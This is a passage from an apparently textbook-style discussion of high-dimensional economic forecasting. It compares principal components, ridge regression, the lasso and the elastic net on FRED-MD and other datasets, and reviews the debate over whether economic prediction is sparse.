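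Statisticians derived these results for the spiked covariance model, in which a few strong directions stand out from uniform noise. Boot and Keijsers (2025), in *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, credit the model to Johnstone and Lu and to Paul, and cite Onatski's 2012 result that principal components do not recover a factor consistently when its strength stays comparable to the noise. The formula assumes that noise is independent across series and over time. Persistent noise produces larger components by chance, which raises the threshold.

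Weak factors are probably common in economic data. A strength of 5 can mean 120 loadings of about 0.2, or five loadings of 1 and 115 of zero. Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Can Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Factor Loadings?*, give the example of an oil supply shock that affects industrial production and little else, and cite several studies of large macroeconomic datasets in which the estimated factors fit only some of the series well.

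### How many components to keep

Adding a component always improves the fit to the predictors, so a forecaster needs some penalty to tell her when to stop. The most widely used ones come from Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*. Let V(k) be the average squared part of the standardized series that k components leave unexplained. One of their criteria is

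IC(k) = ln V(k) + k × (N + T)/(N × T) × ln(min(N, T))

and the k with the lowest value wins. They prove that a penalty finds the true number of factors in large samples if it meets two conditions. It has to shrink to zero as N and T grow, or the criterion would reject real factors. It also has to shrink more slowly than 1/min(N, T), or the criterion would accept noise. The usual AIC penalty of 2/T fails the second condition.

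For N = 120 and T = 60 the penalty is 0.10 per component, so a component has to remove about 10% of the remaining variance. The first component of pure noise removes about 5% (350 out of a total of 7,200), so the criterion correctly rejects it. With a penalty of 2/T, or 0.03, the noise component would pass. But the criterion also rejects the component for the factor of strength 5, which removes about 7% of the variance and has a squared correlation of 0.77 with the factor. In this example the criterion accepts a factor only if its strength is at least about 9.

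Bai and Ng's simulations show the same pattern. With 100 series, 60 dates and five true factors, the criterion chose 4.94 factors on average, while AIC always chose eight, the maximum allowed. With 20 dates, the criterion's average fell to 3.87. With ten dates, it always chose eight, whether there were one, three or five true factors. Bai and Ng consider their criteria accurate when there are at least 40 series and 40 dates.

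*Improved penalization for determining the number of factors in approximate factor models* (Alessi, Barigozzi and Capasso, 2010) proposes multiplying the penalty by an adjustable constant, which makes the estimate more reliable when the series-specific noise is large. But the true number of factors may not be the right number for forecasting. Bai and Ng point out that a factor can affect a whole dataset and still not help predict a particular series. An alternative is to choose the number of factors that would have forecast the target best in the past.

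### Ridge regression

Choosing r is an all-or-nothing decision about each component. Ridge regression avoids it. It keeps all N predictors and chooses the coefficients that minimize

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared coefficients

Ridge regression's penalty λ shrinks the coefficients toward zero, so the fitted model is less sensitive to its sample. Ridge also works when there are more predictors than observations (N > T). Least squares then has infinitely many solutions that fit equally well, and adding the penalty makes the solution unique.

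Its connection with principal components becomes clear when the table is split into its components. Write component j as d × u(t), where the squares of u add up to one over the T dates. The size d is the component's singular value, so d² is its sum of squares. Let c be the sum over dates of u(t) × y(t), which measures how closely the target follows the component. Since the components are uncorrelated with one another, the ridge problem splits into a separate problem for each, which is to choose the coefficient b that minimizes

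(c − d × b)² + λ × b²

The solution is b = d × c/(d² + λ). The component's contribution to the fitted values is therefore c × u(t), exactly what least squares would give it, multiplied by

d²/(d² + λ)

A regression on r components multiplies the first r contributions by 1 and the rest by 0. Here are principal components and ridge regression (with an illustrative λ of 350) for the table with N = 120 and T = 60, if it contains one factor of strength 30 and another of strength 5.

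| Component | d² | Weight with one component | Weight in ridge, λ = 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of strength 30 | 1,984 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Factor of strength 5 | 504 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Largest noise component | 350 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average noise component | 120 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Smallest noise component | 10 | 0 | 0.03 |

Ridge keeps more than half of the weak factor, which the Bai and Ng criterion would reject. But it also loses 15% of the strong factor and keeps a little of each of the 58 noise components.

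How complex is this ridge model? It has 120 coefficients, which says little, because the penalty holds them all down. A better measure is the effective degrees of freedom. Raise the outcome at one date by one unit, see how much the fitted value at that date rises, and add up these responses over all dates. In a component with weight w, the response at date t is w × u(t)². Since the squares of u add up to one, the component contributes exactly w. The total is

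effective degrees of freedom = the sum of d²/(d² + λ) over all components

Least squares with fewer predictors than dates gives every component a weight of 1, so it has N effective degrees of freedom. A regression on r components has r. The ridge model in the table has about 15, nearly all of them from noise components. Its total approaches zero as λ becomes very large and 60 as λ goes to zero. In the second limit, the model fits every quarter exactly (this is ridgeless regression, which a later section covers). Generalized cross-validation uses effective degrees of freedom in place of N, so a forecaster can use it to choose λ.

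Ridge forecasts and component forecasts are often nearly the same. In 2008, Christine De Mol, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin found that the two were highly correlated and about equally accurate over a wide range of penalties on a large panel of macroeconomic series. They treated ridge as a Bayesian method with a prior belief that every coefficient is probably close to zero. The forecasts are similar because the two methods can weight the components almost identically. When every series has a loading of 0.5, the d² of the factor grows roughly in proportion to N × T, while that of the largest noise component grows only in proportion to the length of the table's sides. The ratio between the two is about 6 for N = 120 and T = 60, and about 52 for a table ten times as large in both directions. A λ between them then gives the factor a weight near 1 and all the noise components weights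 near 0, as a regression on one component does. With weak factors, the gap between the d² values is small and the two methods can differ.

### Components against ridge on FRED-MD

Boot and Keijsers measure factor strength by an exponent α, where the sum of squared loadings grows like N^α. At α = 1, component and ridge forecasts approach the best possible forecast equally fast. When α is lower and N is large relative to T, ridge converges more slowly, because a penalty low enough to retain a weak factor also retains more noise. Components should therefore improve relative to ridge as T/N falls.

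Their simulations agree with this as long as the noise is independent over time, with components having the lowest error at every factor strength and sample size. But when each series' noise followed an AR(1) with coefficient 0.7, component forecasts got much worse for weak factors in small samples, while ridge forecasts barely changed. Persistent noise produces large components by chance, and one of them can rank above a real factor, moving it from second place to third. A forecaster who keeps two components then loses the factor entirely, whereas ridge gives the factor and the noise component similar weights. Keeping more components than there were true factors recovered most of the lost accuracy.

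Boot and Keijsers then forecast each of the 127 series in the January 2024 vintage of FRED-MD. Each model used four lags of the target and handled the other variables with principal components, ridge regression or random projections. A random projection replaces the predictors with a small number of randomly weighted sums and runs a regression on those. Averaging the forecasts over 1,000 draws of the weights gives something close to ridge regression. They estimated the models on a rolling window and evaluated the forecasts for 1980 to 2023. They chose the number of components, the ridge penalty and the number of random sums based on past forecasting performance.

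The first experiment varied the window length from about 43 to about 170 months, or from one third to four thirds of the number of predictors. The second kept a ten-year window and compared monthly with quarterly data for the 102 series that appear in both FRED-MD and FRED-QD.

| Window | Approximate T/N | Series for which components beat ridge | Series for which components beat random projections |
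|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 months | 1.17 | about 10% | about 10% |
| About 43 months | 0.33 | close to 40% | close to 40% |
| 120 months | 1.2 | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| 40 quarters | 0.4 | 19.6% | 18.6% |

The relative performance of principal components improved as T/N fell, as the theory predicts, though not at every step. But they never gave the best forecasts for a majority of the series, even with 43 months of data. This may be because macroeconomic series have persistent noise and weak factors, like the data in Boot and Keijsers's second simulation.

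These counts of wins do not show how large the differences were. The Diebold-Mariano statistic compares the accuracy of two forecasts. For one measure of industrial production, it was 1.30 in favour of ridge with the longest window and 1.40 in favour of components with the shortest. Neither value reaches the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The forecasts also cover 2020, when a few very large errors could determine which method had the lower average error. Still, the results favour ridge as the default on data like FRED-MD, though components become more competitive when the window is very short.

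### Components ignore the target

In the industrial production example, one component reduced the MSFE by only 6%, and a second reduced it by another third. Components are ordered by how much they vary, and the one that varies most need not be the one that predicts the target. The order also depends heavily on which series are in the dataset. FRED-MD has far more series on the labor market than on the stock market, so a movement in employment will produce a larger component than a movement in share prices, whatever the forecaster wants to predict.

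Ridge has the same bias in a milder form, because its weights also depend only on d. One remedy is to let the target influence the summaries:

- Targeted predictors, which Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed in 2008: screen the series for their ability to predict the target, and extract components from those that pass.
- Partial least squares: weight each series by its covariance with the target, add up the weighted series, and repeat on what remains unexplained.
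- The three-pass regression filter of Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt: regress each series on the target or another proxy for the relevant factor to get its sensitivity. Then, at each date, regress the values of all the series on those sensitivities to get the factor. Finally, regress the target on the factor. Partial least squares is a special case.
- Scaled components: multiply each series by its slope in a regression of the target on that series alone, and then extract components as usual.

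Peña and Yohai (2025), in *Forecasting High Dimensional Time Series with Dynamic Dimension Reduction*, report that scaled components improved on ordinary ones in the 2022 paper that introduced scaling. Gao and Tsay's *Supervised Dynamic PCA* (2023) adds lags of each series to the scaling regressions. Its theory shows an advantage over ordinary components when N is large relative to T, by a measure that also accounts for factor strength. Wei and Zhang describe a related result by Stefano Giglio and colleagues. When only a few series load on a factor, ordinary factor forecasts can stay wrong even in very large samples, and dropping predictors uncorrelated with the target solves the problem.

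The trouble is that using the target brings back the overfitting that components avoided. Suppose that all 120 series are independent noise and that the target is too. With 60 quarters, the first ordinary component has an average in-sample R² of about 1/60, or 0.02, because it has no opportunity to match the target. The first partial least squares sum is different. It contains 120 accidental covariances, all with the sign that helps the fit, and its R² is about

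N/(N + T + 1) = 120/181 ≈ 0.66

although it is a single predictor. Out of sample it raises the expected squared error by about 22%, while the first ordinary component costs only about 0.3%. The ordinary component's sum of squares over the 60 quarters is about 350, which pins its coefficient down closely, and at a new date the same weighted sum has a variance of only 1. With a real factor in the data the comparison can easily go the other way. But a forecaster can't judge a target-aware component by its in-sample fit, and she has to recompute the weights at every step of an out-of-sample test, from data available at that date.

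### Extra series can hurt

Whether a forecaster should add every series she can find depends on what the extra series have in common with one another. If they are irrelevant and independent, the formula for weak factors gives their effect. Take 20 series with loadings of 0.5, so that the factor has a strength of 5. With 60 dates, the squared correlation between the estimated factor and the true one is 0.82. Adding 100 series of pure noise lowers it to 0.77, adding 580 lowers it to 0.50, and adding 1,480 lowers it to zero. Moderate numbers of irrelevant series therefore do little harm. In a simulation by Stock and Watson, forecasts from 333 series, a quarter of them unrelated to the factors, were as close to the ideal as forecasts from the 250 relevant series alone.

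Extra series do more damage when they share a movement of their own. Jean Boivin and Serena Ng showed in 2006 that more data can make factor forecasts worse when the noise is correlated across series, or when a factor that dominates a small dataset no longer dominates a large one. Suppose the forecaster adds 40 detailed price indexes to the same 20 series, and the indexes share a movement in prices, on which each has a loading of 0.7. That movement has a strength of about 20, against 5 for the original factor, so it becomes the first component. If she keeps only one component, she has replaced the factor she wanted with one she may not need. In Boivin and Ng's forecasting exercise, factors from as few as 40 prescreened series often did as well as, or better than, factors from all 147.

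FRED-MD can have this problem because it includes several overlapping versions of the consumer price index. Stock and Watson's theory allows some correlation between the noise in different series, provided it stays limited as N grows. Adding ever finer breakdowns of the same statistic doesn't meet that condition.

### Factors that are not there

The last failure comes from step 1 of the recipe. Two unrelated series can be highly correlated by accident if both are persistent, as the previous section showed. Such correlations are common in a table with many persistent series, and principal components combine them into what looks like a common factor. Alexei Onatski and Chen Wang analysed these spurious factors in 2021.

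In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2022, revised August 2026), Hamilton, Ma and Xi show that principal components can suggest common factors where none exist. They generated 100 independent series, half of them random walks and half with no persistence, so the true number of factors was zero. With 100 months of data, the first three components accounted for 38% of the total variance. In 1,000 such samples, the Bai and Ng criterion found two factors 67% of the time and three or more in the rest. More data made the error worse. With 1,000 months, the criterion found at least three factors in 99% of the samples.

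Differencing the random walks would solve the problem, but it is often unclear which real series need differencing. Some researchers use the unemployment rate itself and others use its monthly change, and the two behave very differently. Stationary series can also cause trouble. When Hamilton and colleagues replaced the random walks with AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.99, the first component accounted for 36% of the variance even with 1,000 months of data, and the criterion always selected at least one factor.

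Their remedy is to treat every series in the same way. For monthly data, they regress each one on a constant and twelve of its own consecutive values, the latest from 24 months earlier. The residual is the part of today's value that the series' own past could not have predicted two years ago. For a random walk this is just the sum of the last 24 shocks, which has no trend. They then extract components from the residuals instead of the original series. Here is how often the criterion correctly found no factors in the data with random walks, for residuals from forecasts 24, 12 and 1 months ahead:

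| Months of data | Original series | 24 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 13% | 100% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 400 | 0% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 600 | 0% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| 800 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 24-month version fails in short samples because neighbouring residuals share 23 of their 24 shocks, which makes the residuals persistent. Hamilton and colleagues recommend it for datasets of about 50 years or more, and a horizon of one month or one year for shorter ones. However, extreme observations, such as those of 2020, have more influence on the one-month version. In an example with occasional large shocks, values more than four standard deviations from the mean make up 1.4% of one-month residuals but 0.005% of 24-month ones, because summing 24 shocks dilutes a single large one.

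Their proof that the method recovers the factors requires T to grow faster than N, so it does not cover wide data. Simulations with 100 series and 100 months suggest that the one-month version still works when N equals T. But these simulations test whether the method finds the correct number of factors, so a forecaster would still have to check whether the resulting components predict her target.

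## When does it pay to keep only a few predictors?

Ridge regression and principal components draw on every series in the table. A forecaster who suspects that most of her series are useless may prefer to drop them, but Freedman's experiment showed the danger of dropping them by significance tests. The survivors keep their full coefficients, which chance has exaggerated. The lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", selects predictors and shrinks their coefficients in one step. Robert Tibshirani introduced it in 1996, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes it as the most widely used method for fitting sparse models, in which most coefficients are exactly zero. It chooses the coefficients that minimize

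sum of squared errors + λ × sum of absolute coefficients

### How the penalty produces zeros

The formula differs from ridge only in using absolute values instead of squares. To see why this matters, take 60 quarters and predictors that are standardized and uncorrelated with one another. Suppose that least squares gives one of them a coefficient of −0.1, and that λ is 30. If the forecaster starts from zero and moves the coefficient a tiny distance δ towards −0.1, the sum of squared errors falls by about

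2 × 60 × 0.1 × δ = 12δ

The lasso penalty rises by 30δ, which is more than the 12δ improvement in fit, so the coefficient stays at zero. The ridge penalty rises by only 30δ², which is less than 12δ when δ is small, so ridge always moves the coefficient at least some distance away from zero.

With uncorrelated predictors, the lasso solution is simple. Reduce the size of each least squares coefficient by λ/(2T), and set it to zero if it is smaller than that. This is called soft-thresholding. With λ = 30 and T = 60 the threshold is 0.25:

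| | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Lasso | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ridge with the same λ | 0.53 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

The lasso also takes 0.25 off the large coefficient, although that predictor is clearly useful. Some forecasters therefore use the post-lasso, which runs least squares on only the predictors that the lasso kept. This restores the large coefficients to full size, but it also brings back the exaggeration that selection causes.

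The lasso also never needs more than T predictors. If it used 61 predictors with 60 quarters of data, some weighted sum of those 61 columns would equal zero in every quarter, so the forecaster could add any multiple of the weights to the coefficients without changing the fit. If she kept adding them in a direction that does not raise the penalty, one coefficient would eventually reach zero, leaving 60 predictors. A lasso fitted to 60 quarters of FRED-QD, which has 245 quarterly series, would therefore drop at least 185 of them, even if all 245 mattered.

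### When selection beats shrinkage

How large should the threshold be? The least squares coefficient of a useless predictor has a standard deviation of σ/√T, and the largest of N such coefficients is about σ√(2 ln(N)/T), by the same reasoning as for the best of many series. A threshold at that level removes nearly all the useless predictors. It also takes the same amount off each predictor that matters. If s predictors matter, the squared errors in their coefficients add up to about

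s × 2σ² × ln(N)/T

which is why the lasso's error is said to grow like s ln(N)/T. With 60 quarters, 120 predictors and five that matter, this comes to 0.80σ². With 1,000 predictors it is 1.15σ², so a table eight times as wide raises the error by less than half. Ten relevant predictors instead of five would double it. A forecaster who knew the five relevant predictors in advance could use least squares on them at a cost of only 0.09σ², so not knowing them is expensive.

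This derivation assumes uncorrelated predictors. The general theory gives the same rate, but with a constant that is hard to determine. The rate assumes that only s predictors matter and that the effects of the others are zero or negligible. It also assumes that the other predictors cannot nearly cancel out the movements of the relevant ones (the compatibility condition), and that the noise is independent over time and rarely takes extreme values. When the noise is less well behaved, adding predictors does more harm. In the bound that Tonini and colleagues prove for their version of the lasso, which allows for persistent series, a power of N replaces ln(N), and the exponent is larger when extreme values are more common. With an exponent of ½, going from 120 to 480 predictors would double the bound, whereas ln(N) would rise by only 29%.

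The factor s affects the error from selection more than the logarithm does. Suppose 50 predictors together explain half of the outcome's variance and are exactly uncorrelated over the 60 quarters. The table gives the error each method would add to σ² if the forecaster knew the best λ and all relevant predictors were equally important.

| Predictors that matter | Lasso | Ridge | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
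| 2 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

Forecasting the mean would add 1.00 to the error. Ridge's error is the same in every row because it depends only on how much the predictors explain in total. The lasso does far better than ridge when two predictors matter, and their errors are equal when about 13 do. In this example, selecting predictors works better than keeping them all if fewer than about a quarter of them matter.

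In the first row, the λ that forecasts best is lower than the one that would remove all the noise, because a high threshold shrinks the two useful coefficients too much. At the best λ, the lasso keeps both useful predictors and about seven useless ones. A forecaster who tunes the lasso for accuracy should therefore expect false positives even when very few predictors matter.

### Near-duplicates and the elastic net

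Economic predictors are often highly correlated, which makes the set of selected predictors unstable. Suppose one predictor has a true coefficient of 0.5σ, and a second has no effect of its own but a correlation of 0.95 with the first. As λ falls from a very high value, the lasso first selects whichever has the larger sample covariance with the target. With 60 quarters of data, this is the wrong predictor about 27% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 430 quarters, or more than a century. But the mistake hardly affects the forecasts, because using the second predictor in place of the first would add only about 0.02σ² to the squared error.

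More data does not always stop the lasso from keeping irrelevant predictors. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors both matter and have positive coefficients, and a third has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. One unit of the third can replace 0.6 units of each of the others, which adds one unit of penalty and removes 1.2, so the lasso will keep the third predictor in samples of any length. To rule this out, statisticians assume the irrepresentability condition, which limits how closely the irrelevant predictors can follow the relevant ones. Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025), in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, cite evidence that real genetic data often violate it. They also cite a breast cancer study in which several different sets of 70 genes predicted survival equally well.

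The elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie proposed in 2005, adds the ridge penalty to the lasso penalty:

sum of squared errors + λ₁ × sum of absolute coefficients + λ₂ × sum of squared coefficients

If two predictors are nearly identical and their weights should sum to 1, the absolute penalty is the same whether one gets all the weight or each gets half. The squared penalty is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the elastic net, which uses both penalties, splits the weight between them. It can also keep more predictors than there are observations, because the squared penalty has the same effect as adding one artificial observation per predictor.

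Zou and Hastie illustrated this with six predictors, three of them noisy copies of one hidden variable and three of another (one copy in each group had its sign reversed). The lasso's selection was highly unstable, unlike the elastic net's. But when Bratsberg and her co-authors reran the example 100 times and measured forecast errors, the lasso forecast better, even though the elastic net's coefficients were much closer to the true values. Stable coefficients are useful for interpreting a model, but they don't guarantee better forecasts.

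### The lasso on persistent series

Persistence creates the same problem without any true correlation between predictors, because an irrelevant slow-moving series can look by accident like a near-duplicate of a relevant one. Tonini and colleagues propose to remove the persistence before selecting:

1. Fit an ARMA model to each predictor. This forecasts each value from the series' own past values and past shocks. Keep the residuals, which are the parts of the series that its own past did not predict.
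2. Run the lasso on these residuals, together with several past values of the target.

The residuals are nearly independent over time, so accidental correlations between them are about as small as for independent data.

The past values of the target make up for the information that filtering removes. Suppose y(t) = βx(t) + ε(t), and both x and ε are AR(1) series with the same coefficient φ and new shocks u(t) and w(t). Subtracting φ × y(t−1) from both sides gives

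y(t) = φ × y(t−1) + βu(t) + w(t)

so a regression on the residual u and the target's last value has the same β as the original model. If the predictors differ in persistence, this is only an approximation, and filtering can discard useful information.

One set of simulations had 150 observations and 150 predictors, ten of which mattered. All the series and the noise had the same φ. The last column compares the residual version with the plain lasso.

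| φ | Irrelevant predictors kept, plain lasso | Irrelevant predictors kept, residual lasso | MSFE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 13.7% | 1.5% | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 12.3% | 1.6% | 0.42 |

At φ = 0.9, the plain lasso kept about 19 of the 140 irrelevant predictors and the residual version about two. This design favors the residual version, because its model is correct when φ is shared and the predictors accounted for ten times as much variance as the noise. The plain lasso also had no past values of the target. In a second set of simulations, with mixed types of persistence, the residual version's MSFE was still 36% to 55% below the plain lasso's. Past values of the target accounted for part of this gap, since adding them to the plain lasso lowered its MSFE by 4% to 36%, with larger reductions when the noise was strong.

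The test on real data used 309 monthly series for the euro area from 1997 to 2018. The target was consumer price inflation over the next 12 or 24 months, measured relative to current inflation, and each model used a rolling window of 120 months. The benchmark was an autoregression. Here are the results with the published ratios squared to give MSFEs:

| Method | MSFE ratio, 12 months | MSFE ratio, 24 months | Predictors kept (12 / 24 months) |
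|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 1.93 | 1.17 | 66 / 62 |
| Lasso with two extra lags of each predictor | 2.43 | 1.14 | 37 / 33 |
| Factors, plus the lasso on what they leave unexplained | 1.77 | 1.46 | 77 / 72 |
| Lasso after filtering out the persistence of the errors | 1.90 | 2.07 | 3 / 6 |
| Lasso on ARMA residuals | 0.90 | 0.79 | 6 / 12 |

The plain lasso nearly doubled the benchmark's squared error at 12 months, which is a strong reason not to apply it to persistent series without preparation. The residual version beat the benchmark at both horizons, but the difference was statistically significant only at 24 months. The forecasts cover little more than a decade, and they use revised data instead of the figures available at the time. The residual lasso also chose its predictors almost entirely from the consumer price series, so its advantage may come more from how well past prices predict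 inflation than from selection from a broad dataset.

### Is economic prediction sparse?

The simple example above had a break-even point of about 13 relevant predictors out of 50. So which side of it do economic data fall on? The lasso itself cannot answer this, since it returns a sparse model whatever the truth is. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, used a Bayesian model that allows for both possibilities. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown coefficients, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. In their prior, each coefficient is

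- zero, with probability 1 − q
- a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ², with probability q

The model estimates two key parameters from the data. The first, q, is the probability that a predictor is included. The second, γ², controls shrinkage, and a small γ² keeps the included coefficients close to zero. With q = 1 the model is ridge regression, while a low q with a high γ² gives a few large coefficients.

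The prior on q is flat, so 5% is as likely beforehand as 95%. The prior on γ² is less direct. If the predictors are standardized, they explain a share of the outcome's variance of about

qNγ²/(qNγ² + 1)

and the prior on this share is flat as well. For example, 130 predictors could explain half of the variance if all of them had coefficients of around 0.09σ, or if 5% of them had coefficients of around 0.39σ. The prior doesn't favour either version.

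Giannone and colleagues applied the model to six well-known datasets.

| What the model predicts | Predictors | Observations | Estimated share of predictors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | most likely about 23% |
| Economic growth across countries, 1960–85 | 60 | 90 countries | most likely 100% |
| US stock market return above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 years | most likely 100%, but very uncertain |
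| Returns of individual US stocks | 144 | 1.4 million stock-months | intermediate |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 state-years | close to zero |
| US court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 circuit-years | most likely 100% |

Only the murder data produced a sparse model. One predictor, the square of income, entered the model 65% of the time, another about 10% of the time, and the rest much more rarely. For industrial production, 23% of the predictors is about 30, but the data did not identify which 30. Many different sets fitted about equally well, and no predictor was consistently left out. Liberty Street Economics' *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2018), the researchers' own summary for a general audience, adds that clearer patterns appeared only when they forced q to be very small. A researcher who assumes that few predictors matter will therefore tend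 to find a few that seem important.

They also tested forecasts out of sample. Averages over models with at most five or ten predictors were generally less accurate than averages over models of all sizes, except for the murder data, and for the stock market, model size made little difference. Forecasts from the single best small model were usually even less accurate. The lasso and several other selection methods beat the full average in only a few cases, and by small margins. Some of the full model's advantage must therefore come from averaging many models instead of relying on one, however many predictors are truly relevant.

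These results may not hold for datasets with more predictors than observations. All six datasets have more observations than predictors, and only two are single time series of the kind that macroeconomic forecasters use. However, the out-of-sample tests used smaller training samples. The first one for industrial production had 119 months for 130 predictors, and those for economic growth had 45 countries for 60 predictors.

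### Does the answer depend on the prior?

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) reran the model on five of the six datasets, leaving out the individual stocks, and argued that the prior produces the dense result.

A predictor counts as included whenever its coefficient is not exactly zero, however small it is. In the stock market data, two predictors entered the model 46% and 44% of the time, but their coefficients when included were centred on zero. An economist who saw those estimates would drop both predictors. Other predictors had coefficients clearly away from zero but were included only slightly more often.

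They then added two columns of random numbers to each dataset. With the murder data, the model rarely included them, as it should (1.6% and 3.9% of the time). With industrial production, it included them 12% and 21% of the time, not far below the average for the real predictors. With the court rulings, it included them about 20% of the time. It did worse on the remaining two datasets.

Finally, Fava and Lopes replaced the normal distribution for the included coefficients with a Student-t, which allows a few coefficients to be much larger than the rest. The model then selected fewer predictors. Neither version performed well in their simulations, so they do not claim that the Student-t version gives the right answer. They conclude that the method isn't robust enough to rule out sparsity.

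There seems to be no direct reply to this objection, but the published version of the original study includes relevant checks. Giannone and colleagues tried a prior that draws the included coefficients from two normal distributions, one wide and one narrow, and reported similar results. They also simulated data with 100 predictors and 200 observations, in which 5, 10 or all 100 predictors mattered. The model generally recovered the right share of relevant predictors, even when the true coefficients were not normally distributed, but it tended to find too few when the predictors explained only 5% of the outcome's variance. The lasso found far too few when all 100 mattered. Giannone and colleagues also concede that their method could perform poorly if its assumption about the included coefficients is badly wrong.

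Fava and Lopes are right that a posterior for q cannot separate a coefficient of zero from one of nearly zero, and their results with random columns show that a high inclusion probability is weak evidence that a particular predictor matters. But a forecaster only needs to know whether dropping all the small coefficients would make her forecasts worse, and the out-of-sample comparisons suggest that it usually would. Similarly, *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) finds that a flat prior leads to a dense model of the factors behind asset returns, and that the model prices assets less accurately under a prior centred on about five factors, though still better than its competitors.

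### Estimating one effect is a different problem

Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026) also criticize sparsity in *The Fragility of Sparsity*. They consider research that estimates the effect of one variable, such as the effect of abortion rates on crime, and uses the lasso to choose among many control variables. They propose two tests of the sparsity assumption. The first checks whether the lasso's in-sample errors are much larger than those of least squares. The second checks whether the two methods' estimates of the effect differ by more than chance allows. Both tests tend to reject sparsity in the three studies the paper re-examines.

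These tests do not show that sparse models forecast badly. If a researcher leaves out a control that is correlated with her variable of interest, her estimate is wrong because the variable's coefficient absorbs part of the control's effect. This does not hurt a forecast as long as the variable and the control continue to move together. One of the three studies uses essentially the same state crime data as the murder example, the only one of the six examples to come out sparse. The two results need not conflict, because a few predictors can be enough to forecast murder rates but not to isolate the effect of abortion on them. Kolesár and his co-authors recommend least squares unless the number of predictors is close to or above the number of observations. That would be poor advice for forecasting, since least squares with 30 predictors and 60 observations already doubles the squared error.

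Their other finding, that lasso estimates depend on arbitrary choices about how to code the predictors, does carry over to forecasting. Some columns in the crime data were redundant, and the estimated effect of abortion rates on violent crime ranged from −0.22 to −0.11 depending on which ones the researchers removed. Least squares gives the same estimate in every case. Forecasters often face such choices. Suppose inflation responds to the monthly change in unemployment. If the table has a column for the change, one coefficient of 1 is enough. If it has this month's rate and last month's rate instead, the model needs coefficients of 1 and −1, and the lasso penalty is twice as large for the same forecast.

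### Common factors make coefficients dense

Whether a model is sparse also depends on whether its columns are the original series or combinations of them. A forecast that uses only the first principal component is sparse in the components but dense in the original series. Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, prove that if a few factors drive both the target and the predictors, the best linear forecast spreads its weight over many series. *L2-relaxation for Economic Prediction* (2025) likewise treats a factor structure as a reason to expect dense coefficients.

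The earlier example with one factor and loadings of 0.5 shows why. Suppose the target depends only on the factor, with a coefficient of 1. The best forecast then gives every series the same coefficient, which is 0.083 with 20 series and 0.016 with 120. Five series would capture only 56% of the factor's variance, even if their coefficients were known exactly, compared with 97% for all 120.

The argument assumes that the predictors help only through the factors. Liao and colleagues point out that if the target also responds to movements specific to one series, the coefficients can be sparse. For example, the oil price may predict petrol prices directly. The dense result therefore follows from a factor model that fits many macroeconomic series, and it need not hold for every target.

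They also show that if the number of informative predictors is comparable to T, an unpenalized regression on exactly those predictors still forecasts worse than one on the true factors, because it has too many coefficients to estimate. They propose adding pure-noise predictors, which a later section covers.

### Good forecasts from the wrong predictors

Bratsberg and colleagues show that the lasso doesn't always do badly when factors drive the data. With biological data in mind, they consider the same kind of model, in which a few hidden variables drive both the outcome and the predictors. The number of nonzero coefficients grows with N, but the sum of their absolute values stays bounded. In the example above, the sum is 1.67 for 20 series and 1.94 for 120, and it never exceeds 2. The lasso penalizes this sum, not the number of nonzero coefficients, so a dense model of this kind doesn't require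 a large penalty.

Their simulations had 100 observations, three hidden variables and between five and 10,000 predictors. As the number of predictors grew, the lasso's forecast error fell, but the error in its coefficients rose. Each added predictor was another noisy measurement of the same three variables, and the lasso could combine a modest number of them into a good substitute for the whole set. In the one-factor example, 40 of the 120 series would capture 91% of the factor's variance if the forecaster knew the right coefficients. Many different sets of 40 would do equally well, so the set the lasso picks has no special meaning. Bratsberg and her co-authors found several sets with no predictors in common that forecast about equally well, and illustrated this with breast cancer data too.

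Accurate lasso forecasts therefore don't show that the true model is sparse or that the selected predictors cause the outcome. But the simulations used independent observations, so the lasso may not do as well on persistent economic series, where the euro-area results were poor.

### Sparse portfolios from 432 million candidates

Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, found that sparse models can overtake dense ones, but in their setting this happened only after they enormously expanded the set of candidate predictors. They built portfolios of US stocks from trading strategies based on 130 characteristics of each company, such as its recent return or cash holdings. To get more candidates, they put random combinations of the characteristics through sine and cosine functions. They trained each model on 180 months of data, traded with it for one month, and repeated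 this for each of the 360 months from 1993 to 2022.

With more candidates than months, both of their methods fit the training data exactly. The dense method, ridgeless regression, chose the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The sparse method, basis pursuit, chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which the lasso approaches as λ goes to zero. Basis pursuit needs at most 180 strategies, however many candidates there are.

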